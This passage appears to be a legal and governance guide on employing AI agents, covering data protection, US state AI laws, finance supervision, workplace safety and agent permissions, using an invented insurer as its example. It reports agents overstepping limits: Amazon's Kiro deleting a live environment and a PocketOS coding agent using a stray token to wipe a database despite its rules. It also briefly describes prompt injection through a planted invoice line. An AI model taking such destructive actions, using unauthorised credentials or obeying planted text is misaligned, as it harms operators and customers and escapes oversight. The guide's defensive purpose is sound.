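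The GDPR also requires the firm to explain the logic of solely automated decisions and to assess the risks to people before evaluating them on a large scale. Fines for violating people's rights under the regulation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the firm informs the person, offers human intervention and provides a way to contest the result. It keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the 72 seconds are relevant under UK law too.

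Data protection law can make it harder to test an agent for discrimination, because a test for racial bias may need data on race. The EU's July 2026 amendment lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, if the processing is strictly necessary and subject to strict safeguards.

### State laws in Illinois, California and Colorado

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe already prohibits unjustified disadvantage to protected groups, whatever tool caused it. Several US states have added rules specifically for AI.

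Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act with effect from January 1, 2026. An employer violates the Act if its use of AI has the effect, intended or not, of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment. The employer also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics, and it must notify employees when it uses AI for these purposes. An employer that uses an agent to recommend which claims handlers to promote would owe that notice even if the recommendations were fair.

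California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in employment regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they still apply when a person approves the decision. Employers must keep the related records for four years. If someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Vendors can also face discrimination claims, as *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates.

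Colorado's law has changed the most. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect, with a narrower statute that applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential public services if the output of an automated system "materially influences" them, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

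A firm that deploys such a system must give notice before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the firm has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask the firm to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The firm must keep compliance records for three years.

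The law exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or draft information for human review, but an agent that drafts claim decisions probably doesn't qualify, because a draft refusal is also a recommendation. The insurer has a stronger claim to another exemption, which deems insurers compliant "in the practice of insurance" if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute against unfair discrimination through consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. That exemption does not cover how the insurer treats its own staff and job applicants. Health insurers must also check House Bill 26-1139, a separate Colorado law on AI in coverage decisions that takes effect on the same day, according to the National Law Review.

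Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties. Until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says detailed rules are due before January 1, 2027. A revised draft in October included a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a narrower presumption and at least a year to comply. The attorney general's office had promised only that it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed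 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

A second set of California rules, under the state's consumer privacy law, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to firms above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only if the system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

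If a recruiter genuinely reviews an agent's ranking of applicants, the employer can fall outside California's privacy rules. The ranking would still be subject to California's employment regulations and, for a job in Colorado, to Colorado's act. An employer that hires in both states therefore gains little from designing its process around the most lenient definition.

### Supervision rules in finance

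Financial regulators mostly apply their existing supervision rules to AI. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must have written procedures, designate qualified supervisors and review correspondence with clients. In June 2024, FINRA confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

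An agent can also bring a broker's messages under stricter rules by sending them to more people. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a message sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days no longer counts as correspondence. If a broker's agent emails 300 retail clients overnight to recommend a bond fund, a qualified supervisor must normally approve the email before it goes out, and the firm must keep it as a business record. Procedures written for a broker who sends 20 emails a day may no longer be reasonable. The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a firm for failing reasonably to supervise someone who breaks securities law. The firm has a defence if it had, and followed, procedures that could be expected to prevent and detect the violation.

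The UK goes further in financial services and makes named individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against that manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

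The insurer's underlying duties include handling claims promptly and fairly and not rejecting them unreasonably. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. These rules apply equally to motor, home and health claims, regardless of what the EU's high-risk list covers.

The FCA has not written separate AI rules. Its board commissioned the Mills Review, which reported in July 2026. The review recommended, among other steps, that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its frameworks. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* quotes FCA chair Ashley Alder calling reliance on the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime "critical" to keeping pace with change.

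Managers may find that approach hard to follow. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the FCA's recent findings on good practice in AI do little to clarify what it expects of managers. Rundle is a partner at a law firm that advises on such matters, but the complaint has some merit, because "reasonable steps" doesn't specify how many of an agent's decisions a manager should have someone check. The insurer's head of claims would still have trouble defending the present arrangement, because they know the agent's error rate and can give handlers more time.

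## Applying workplace safety law to AI tools

The insurer's reviewer has 72 seconds for each draft and may miss errors that hurt customers. The same workload may also make the reviewer ill, which is a matter for workplace safety law. This law is decades older than AI agents and applies to offices as well as factories. An employer can often break it before anyone is harmed.

### Four versions of the general duty

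Safety statutes usually combine detailed rules on particular dangers, such as asbestos, with a general duty that covers everything else. AI tools mostly fall under the general duty.

In the UK, section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. This duty includes providing safe systems of work and the training and supervision staff need. Section 3 requires the employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. An employer that breaches either section commits a criminal offence.

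In the EU, Directive 89/391, which member states have put into their national laws, requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work. Article 6 is unusually relevant to AI agents because it requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce monotonous work and work done at a preset pace, and to consult workers or their representatives when they plan to introduce new technology.

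The US duty is narrower. The general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Tiring screen work will rarely meet that test, but an agent's false report to a mechanic that a live machine is switched off could.

Every Australian state and territory except Victoria has adopted a model workplace safety law, with variations. It binds any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a category wider than employers, and covers psychological as well as physical health. Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the model law, advises that businesses must consult workers before introducing technology that may affect health or safety. Designers of AI tools also have duties, including telling businesses that use the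 tools about known hazards.

Australian regulators use these powers in offices. In September 2025, the New South Wales regulator halted a university's redundancy process because of the psychological risk to staff (Allens, *Recent developments in work health and safety law*, 2025).

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The English Court of Appeal explained the phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

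This is stricter than the Hand formula from negligence law, under which a firm may skip any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose the insurer expects its checking workload to make one reviewer ill every two years, and values the harm of each illness at €80,000. The expected harm is 0.5 × €80,000 = €40,000 a year. Spreading the work over more people would prevent it and cost €60,000 a year. The insurer could decline under the Hand formula, because €60,000 is more than €40,000, but probably not under the safety statute, because a cost of one and a half times the harm is not grossly disproportionate. It probably could decline under the statute if the cost were €600,000 a year. *Edwards* sets no fixed multiple, and few employers can estimate the harm of an illness this precisely.

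Under section 18 of Australia's model law, the employer considers, in order, how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the firm knows or ought to know about it, which controls are available and suitable, and finally what they cost. In the UK, an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which is harder if it never assessed the workload.

The EU directive does not contain the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission challenged the UK's use of it for that reason, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. In the United States, the regulator must show that the employer had a feasible way to remove or substantially reduce the hazard.

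### Who the duty protects

All four versions protect the firm's employees. The UK and Australian versions also protect members of the public whose health or safety the work puts at risk. None protects a client's money, so the customer whose kitchen claim the insurer wrongly refused must rely on the policy and insurance regulation.

The lodger, however, got an electric shock after the insurer's letter called the wiring safe. Section 3 could in principle cover that letter, since the insurer's business exposed the lodger to a physical risk. The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone was injured. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over bacteria in a cooling tower without proof that any passer-by had inhaled them. Still, a prosecution over one wrong sentence in a claims letter would be novel. Section 3 matters more to hospitals,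 care homes and maintenance firms, where staff who act on an agent's output could physically harm other people.

### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales is the first Australian state to include AI in its workplace safety statute. Its *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Under a new section 19(3)(c1), the primary duty of care requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

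Section 21A concerns the allocation of work. The business must ensure, to the same standard, that work allocated by a digital work system does not endanger workers. It must also consider whether the allocation creates any of these risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
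- unlawful discrimination

If the insurer operated in Sydney, section 19(3)(c1) would clearly cover its claims agent. Whether section 21A applied would depend on whether the agent was set up to allocate work. Software that puts 400 drafts a day into reviewers' queues does this, but an agent that helps a handler with one letter on request probably doesn't. In *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026), the law firm Holding Redlich reads "allocation" as including how much time a worker gets for the task, which would bring in the 72 seconds per draft. The firm also thinks that a business may breach section 21A if it cannot show it assessed the four risks, even if nobody is hurt, and that a business that bought its system from a vendor must still be able to explain how the system works and why it is set up that way.

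The Act also lets union officials with a safety entry permit require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. According to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a company that refuses can be fined up to A$66,770, but it need not help if doing so would break another law.

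The main duties in the New South Wales Act on digital work systems had not started as of mid-2026. The Act received assent on February 18, 2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* lists only the provisions on developing inspection guidelines as in force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that the rest will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines. Employers should check for a later announcement but gain little by waiting for one, because the existing primary duty has always covered these risks, as Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* points out. A business can be fined up to about A$11.15 million for the most serious breaches of safety duties.

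Employers objected mainly to the inspections. In *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), Business NSW complained of red tape and a break with nationally consistent safety law, and wanted only government inspectors to have access. Greenwood, on behalf of the same lobby group, worried in *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026) that because some builders run everything through one portal, an official checking rosters might also see the builder's profit margin or the date of an expensive concrete pour. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the election due in March 2027.

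The government replied that the Act's existing protections for data and its penalties for misusing inspection powers still apply. The treasurer told parliament that officials could not go on "a fishing expedition" through a firm's systems. NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* also cites more than 366 incidents involving gig food delivery riders, including seven deaths. Those figures support regulating apps that hurry riders through traffic, but they do not show how many of the incidents an algorithm caused, and they are little help in deciding what a claims department should do.

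Permit holders could already inspect digital systems relevant to a suspected breach, as SafeWork NSW notes, but the business must now help them do it. Both sides made this inspection power sound newer than it is. The help matters because permit holders can see very little without a login. Greenwood's worry about unrelated data is reasonable, and the guidelines could address it by letting the business export the relevant records instead of giving access to the whole portal.

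Other Australian governments may follow. Victoria has committed to laws against unfair uses of AI at work, including intrusive surveillance, according to HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*. In October 2026, a review of the model law called for a national AI strategy to address work allocation and intensity (ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*).

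### How an agent can harm the people who use it

The most obvious hazard is checking the agent's drafts, which can be both dull and demanding. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that automating the interesting tasks can leave work with little variety, while automating the routine ones can leave a worker with only hard cases. The second problem could easily arise at the insurer. If the agent settles the broken-window claims by itself, the reviewers will spend their days reading claims about house fires and fatal accidents and looking at the photographs.

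Pace is a related problem. A handler who writes decisions can slow down on a difficult file, but when an agent fills the queue, work keeps arriving at the same rate. Staff who run several agents at once also have to keep track of multiple unfinished jobs.

Agents and the software around them also record a lot of data. To work out how many reviewers it needs, the insurer might log how long each draft stays open, and a manager might later use the same log to rank the reviewers. Safe Work Australia calls this "scope creep" and links monitoring to fatigue and to workers' loss of control over how they do their jobs. Another hazard it lists is holding workers responsible for AI decisions they can neither control nor explain.

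The most serious injuries are likely in physical work. If the insurer's agent prepares a visit sheet for a loss adjuster, who inspects the damage, and the sheet wrongly states that the power to a flooded kitchen is off, the adjuster could be electrocuted. An agent can cause such harm without controlling any machinery, because people act on what it writes. A flawed care plan could injure the nurse who lifts a patient as well as the patient, and a wrong work order could send a technician to a pressurised pipe.

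### Evidence of strain

The most informative studies date from 2026 and rely largely on workers' own accounts. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees, through observation and more than 40 interviews. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they report that staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. A study of one company with no comparison group can't show how common this is, but it suggests that an employer may have a workload problem even if it never raised a target.

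*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues, comes closer to the insurer's case. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose tools needed little. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced the mental fog that the title calls "brain fry". However, those who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores. The survey took place at one point in time, so the tired workers may have had harder jobs. Several of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for the insurer's reviewers, whose work is almost entirely oversight.

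Union research is less positive. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched*, from September 2026, reports that over three-quarters of workers in Australia had seen no fall in their workload from AI, including the one in eight who did more unpaid overtime than before AI arrived. The first figure includes people whose workload stayed the same, which is disappointing but not a hazard. The overtime figure is more worrying, although AI did not necessarily cause the increase.

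None of this research counted injuries or diagnosed illness, but it is enough to make strain foreseeable, so an employer that puts staff on full-time checking can hardly leave strain out of its risk assessment. The insurer can't use the research to predict how many of its reviewers will fall ill. It has to find that out from its own overtime and sick leave records and from conversations with staff.

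### The duty to provide a safe system of work

Regulators enforce the safety statutes. A worker in England who wants compensation normally sues under the common law, because section 47 of the 1974 Act rules out a civil claim for breach of its general duties.

The leading case is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co v English* (1938). Haulage machinery crushed a miner who was leaving the pit at the end of a shift. The company argued that it had left the system of work to a qualified manager, as mining law required. The House of Lords held the company liable because an employer has a non-delegable duty to take reasonable care to provide competent staff, adequate equipment, a proper system of work and effective supervision.

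The same reasoning should apply if the insurer lets its vendor decide how fast drafts reach the reviewers or what a visit sheet contains. The vendor may also be at fault, but the injured adjuster can sue the insurer as their employer. The insurer still owes only reasonable care, so the claim would probably fail if neither the insurer nor anyone it relied on was careless.

Britain's Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 may help employees when a defect originates with the vendor. If a third party's fault makes work equipment defective and the defect injures an employee, the Act treats the employer as negligent too. Parliament passed it in response to cases such as a tool shattering because of a manufacturing flaw. Whether software alone counts as equipment is unsettled.

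Claims for mental illness are harder to win. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume that an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular problem or vulnerability. The signs of impending harm must be plain enough for a reasonable employer to realise it should act. The court also treated the size of the workload as relevant, and the insurer's own records could be used as evidence against it. A company whose system logs 400 approvals by one person in a day will struggle to deny that it knew about the workload, especially if the reviewer has also complained of sleeplessness to a manager.

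In the United States, employees injured at work generally receive workers' compensation, which does not depend on fault but usually prevents them from suing the employer for negligence. States differ widely on whether it covers mental illness without a physical injury.

### A risk assessment for the insurer's reviewers

The steps for managing risk are the same for an AI agent as for a forklift. Safe Work Australia lists them as identifying hazards, assessing risks, controlling those risks, and monitoring and reviewing the controls, with consultation throughout. UK and EU law also require employers to assess risks to their workers.

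The assessment starts with how long the work takes. Suppose the insurer watches its reviewers for a week and finds that reading a draft and the documents behind it takes about 6.2 minutes, five minutes more than they now get. Checking 400 drafts a day would then take just over 41 hours. The reviewers say that their attention fades after about five hours, so the insurer limits each person to five hours of checking a day, which means it needs nine reviewers. If it has only three, they can check about 145 drafts a day, and the insurer has to slow the agent down or hire more reviewers.

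This entry deals with strain. Whether 6.2 minutes is enough to catch the agent's errors is a separate question that needs its own test.

The table shows what the finished assessment might look like if the new arrangement starts on January 11, 2027. All the details are invented.

| Hazard | People exposed | Control | Consultation | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many drafts to check | Claims reviewers, including temporary staff | The queue releases only as many drafts as the reviewers on shift can read; five hours of checking a day at most | Reviewers time a sample of files before the insurer sets the limit | April 12, 2027 |
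| Pace set by the queue | Claims reviewers | Reviewers can pause the queue or set a hard file aside without a manager's approval | Reviewers try the pause function for two weeks | April 12, 2027 |
| Monitoring of approval times | Claims reviewers | Managers see team totals, which they use only to plan staffing | Written agreement with staff representatives before logging starts | April 12, 2027 |
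| Distressing files | Reviewers of injury and death claims | Photographs stay hidden until needed; staff rotate weekly | Private conversations as well as a team meeting | February 8, 2027 |
| Wrong safety information on visit sheets | Loss adjusters and contractors on site | The agent may not state that power or gas is off; a competent person tests before anyone enters | Adjusters describe what they check on arrival | Before the first visit, then February 8, 2027 |

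Most of these controls change the work itself instead of training staff to cope with it. The model law requires a business to eliminate a risk if that is reasonably practicable and only otherwise to minimise it, so a course on coping with stress can't take the place of a shorter queue. The control in the last row comes closest to elimination because it stops the agent from giving a false assurance that an adjuster could act on. The adjuster still needs the on-site test, since the power may be on regardless of what the sheet contains.

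The insurer will sometimes have to review the assessment before the dates in the table. Safe Work Australia's triggers for a review include a new hazard, a justified request from a health and safety representative, and a planned change, such as a software update, that may bring risks the existing controls do not cover. Such changes will be common with an agent. If the vendor moves to a model that writes longer drafts, 6.2 minutes may no longer be enough, and the insurer should time the work again before the switch.

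## Deciding what an agent may do and what it may access

A slower queue gives the insurer's reviewers time to read drafts, but it does not affect actions that never enter the queue. An agent that can send letters, move money or delete records by itself may cause harm before anyone reviews the case. The employer controls this risk mainly through the access it gives the agent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to choose its own steps. An agent that can delete a database but must ask first has a large action-space and little autonomy. Reducing the action-space is the more dependable control, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. A rule that the agent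 must ask first works only if the software follows it and someone reads the request.

### Sorting tasks

A single task usually involves several actions with different risks. In the kitchen floor claim, for example, reading the policy is much safer than emailing the customer or making a payment. The employer should therefore list the actions in each task, including any that the tools allow but nobody intends to use, and ask four questions about each one:

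1. How much harm could one error do? The employer should consider the worst plausible result, not the average.
2. Can the firm undo it, and at what cost? An agent can reschedule a meeting, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.
3. How would anyone notice? A customer who receives too little may complain. One who receives too much probably won't, and one who gets a wrong but well-written refusal may believe it.
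4. How many cases would the error affect before someone noticed?

A small error can become expensive if it goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent misreads a clause that matters in 5% of its 400 daily decisions, and each wrong decision costs €500. The agent then makes 20 wrong decisions a day, at a daily cost of €10,000. If a complaint reveals the error after 30 working days, the error has affected 600 claims and cost €300,000. A spot check that found it on the first day would have limited the loss to €10,000.

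IMDA also lists factors that make an error more likely, such as a complex task, several agents working together, or a vendor's product whose workings the firm can't see. Another factor is contact with outside material, which may contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows. This attack is known as prompt injection. A claims agent routinely reads outside material, and a dishonest customer could add a line to an invoice telling the agent to approve the claim.

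The employer should classify an action by the most serious answer, not by an average of the answers. If an action is cheap, visible and confined to one case but could kill someone, the risk of death should decide its class.

Dayos, which sells automation software, used a similar procedure for its own IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to live software.

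The case study gives no error rates, and Dayos's classification of requests for access to systems as fully reversible is doubtful. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read information in the system.

### Matching each class to a level of access

The table gives the highest level of access that each set of answers can justify. An employer can always choose a lower one.

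| Answers to the four questions | Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need only information | Read only | Search and report, without changing or sending anything |
| An error could do serious harm, or the firm could not put it right | Draft for approval | Prepare an action that a person then approves |
| Harm would be limited, and the firm could absorb it and would soon notice | Act within limits | Act up to caps that software enforces, and pass everything else to a person |
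| Harm would be trivial, obvious and easy to undo | Act alone | Act without approval, while staff check a sample later |

Read-only access protects the firm's records and is a sensible place to start with an unfamiliar tool. It saves less work, because staff still carry out every action themselves. It also doesn't prevent bad advice, and it protects confidential data only if the agent has no way to send that data elsewhere.

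Drafting for approval means that a person checks the agent's work before it reaches the customer. Bank of Singapore uses agents this way to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, and its staff make the decisions. Review takes staff time, which came to about 41 hours a day for the insurer's 400 drafts. The protection depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

Frequent approval requests can lead people to approve them without reading. The Chinese technology company Tencent tries to prevent this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by basing default permissions on risk. The agent can read files freely. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. Lasting permission reduces interruptions but also covers later uses that nobody has reviewed, so the software asks for approval again if a previously approved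 command looks suspicious.

An agent that acts within limits leaves people free for the difficult cases, and the employer can calculate in advance the most it could lose. This requires a cap on the daily total as well as on each payment, because an agent that can pay up to €300 at a time could still pay out €300,000 in a thousand payments. The limits must be part of the payment system, because the agent may ignore them if they are only in its instructions.

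Employers can reasonably let an agent act without approval where approval would add little except delay. Errors will then continue until a sample check or a complaint reveals them, and staff may forget how to do the work and be unable to take over if the agent fails. The agent should still have access only to what its task requires, so one that resets passwords should not be able to read the payroll.

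### The Amazon outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business lost access to one of its systems for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

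The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, summarising the newspaper's account, reports that Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, "small but entirely foreseeable".

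Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only one region's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the report of a second event affecting its cloud business entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

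The two sides disagree more about what to call the cause than about what the employer should have done. On either account, the permissions were too broad, and the employer is responsible for setting them. Amazon could have prevented the outage by giving Kiro its own role without the power to delete a live environment, whatever the engineer's role allowed. A second approval would probably have prevented it too, if the approver had seen that the plan involved deletion.

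A person could have made the same mistake, as Amazon says, which is a reason to restrict people as well as agents. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss of its live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

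The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it came across login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked across the whole Railway account. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

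The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported.

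PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. That text is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards. IMDA warns that even the reasoning an agent displays as it works may not faithfully explain its actions. The deletion itself is better evidence that instructions can't replace a technical barrier, as Crane also concludes.

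Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and says Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or type of operation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed but that its setup process had not made the choice obvious. These tokens are limited to particular projects, so one that covered the live project might still have permitted the deletion.

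Railway also admitted that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, while deletions sent directly by software took effect immediately. It has since extended the delay to both. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee said in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the documentation already described such deletions as permanent. Although PocketOS could have read that warning, Railway was in a position to remove the danger for every customer.

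Keeping the token out of the agent's reach was the employer's best chance of preventing the loss. PocketOS could have stored it elsewhere or run the agent on a separate machine that held no credentials for live systems. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known how powerful the token was. A small firm can't test every token, but it can assume that an agent may use any credential the agent can read. Requiring approval for every command that contacts an outside service might also have worked, if the person approving the command had understood it. A backup with another provider would have made the deletion much less harmful.

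Companies outside the software industry are also at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

### Wrong advice at Amazon, and a disputed sign-off rule

An agent can contribute to an outage without changing anything itself. Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week in early March 2026, including one of about six hours that kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to the company, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

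Amazon could have removed the old page or kept the tool from searching it. Limiting what the tool could change would not have helped, because the engineer acted on its advice. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's case studies, had a similar problem when its agent answered security questionnaires from a collection that included expired documents. The company labelled the documents by version and expiry date and let the agent use only current ones. The insurer could do the same with old policy wordings.

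Whether Amazon also introduced new sign-off rules is disputed. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report of an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to that report, a weekly meeting would cover new safeguards, including a requirement that more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that internal documents seen by CNBC contained a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also reported that a draft for the meeting had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting.

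Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The claim and the denial could both be partly true if the extra checks covered all critical changes, whether or not an engineer used AI, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. An employer that adopts a sign-off rule should put it in writing, because a court or regulator may later ask what staff had to do.

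### What Singapore asks of deployers

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI on January 22, 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). It lists four things deployers should do.

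The first is to assess and limit the risks in advance. The firm should give each agent only the tools and data its task needs, a principle known as least privilege, and be able to take a faulty agent offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department and listed in a central register. A separate identity would prevent the insurer's claims system from recording an agent's edits as the handler's. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Least privilege would have prevented the Kiro outage, but this limit on users alone would not have, because the agent had exactly its operator's permissions, according to the Financial Times.

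Second, people must stay accountable. The firm divides responsibilities among its leaders, technical teams and users, and requires approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also tracks how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

The third part covers testing and monitoring. Firms should test every step an agent takes as well as its final answer, introduce the agent gradually and keep logs. A new model or tool should trigger a review. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

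Users need to know what the agent can do, what they are responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They also need enough practice to do essential work without it.

The framework leaves the hardest choices to the employer. It sets no threshold for a high-stakes action and no minimum number of tests. Its examples of irreversible actions that may need approval include sending messages and making payments, which would cover most of what a claims agent does. But it also says that people can't continuously oversee every agent, and one of its models of human involvement requires approval only for payments above a set amount, which the insurer has to choose.

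### Three of the insurer's tasks

The table applies the four questions to three tasks. The limits and costs discussed below it are invented.

| Task | Possible harm | Can the insurer undo it? | Who would notice? | Cases affected | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer whether an invoice has arrived | Small | Yes, with a second message | The customer, quickly | Usually one | Act alone |
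| Paying a small claim in full | Up to €300 | Only if the recipient repays | Perhaps nobody without a sample | Many, if a rule is wrong | Act within limits |
| Refusing a large claim | An unrepaired home | Partly, by paying late | Perhaps nobody | Many, if the agent misreads a clause | Draft for approval |

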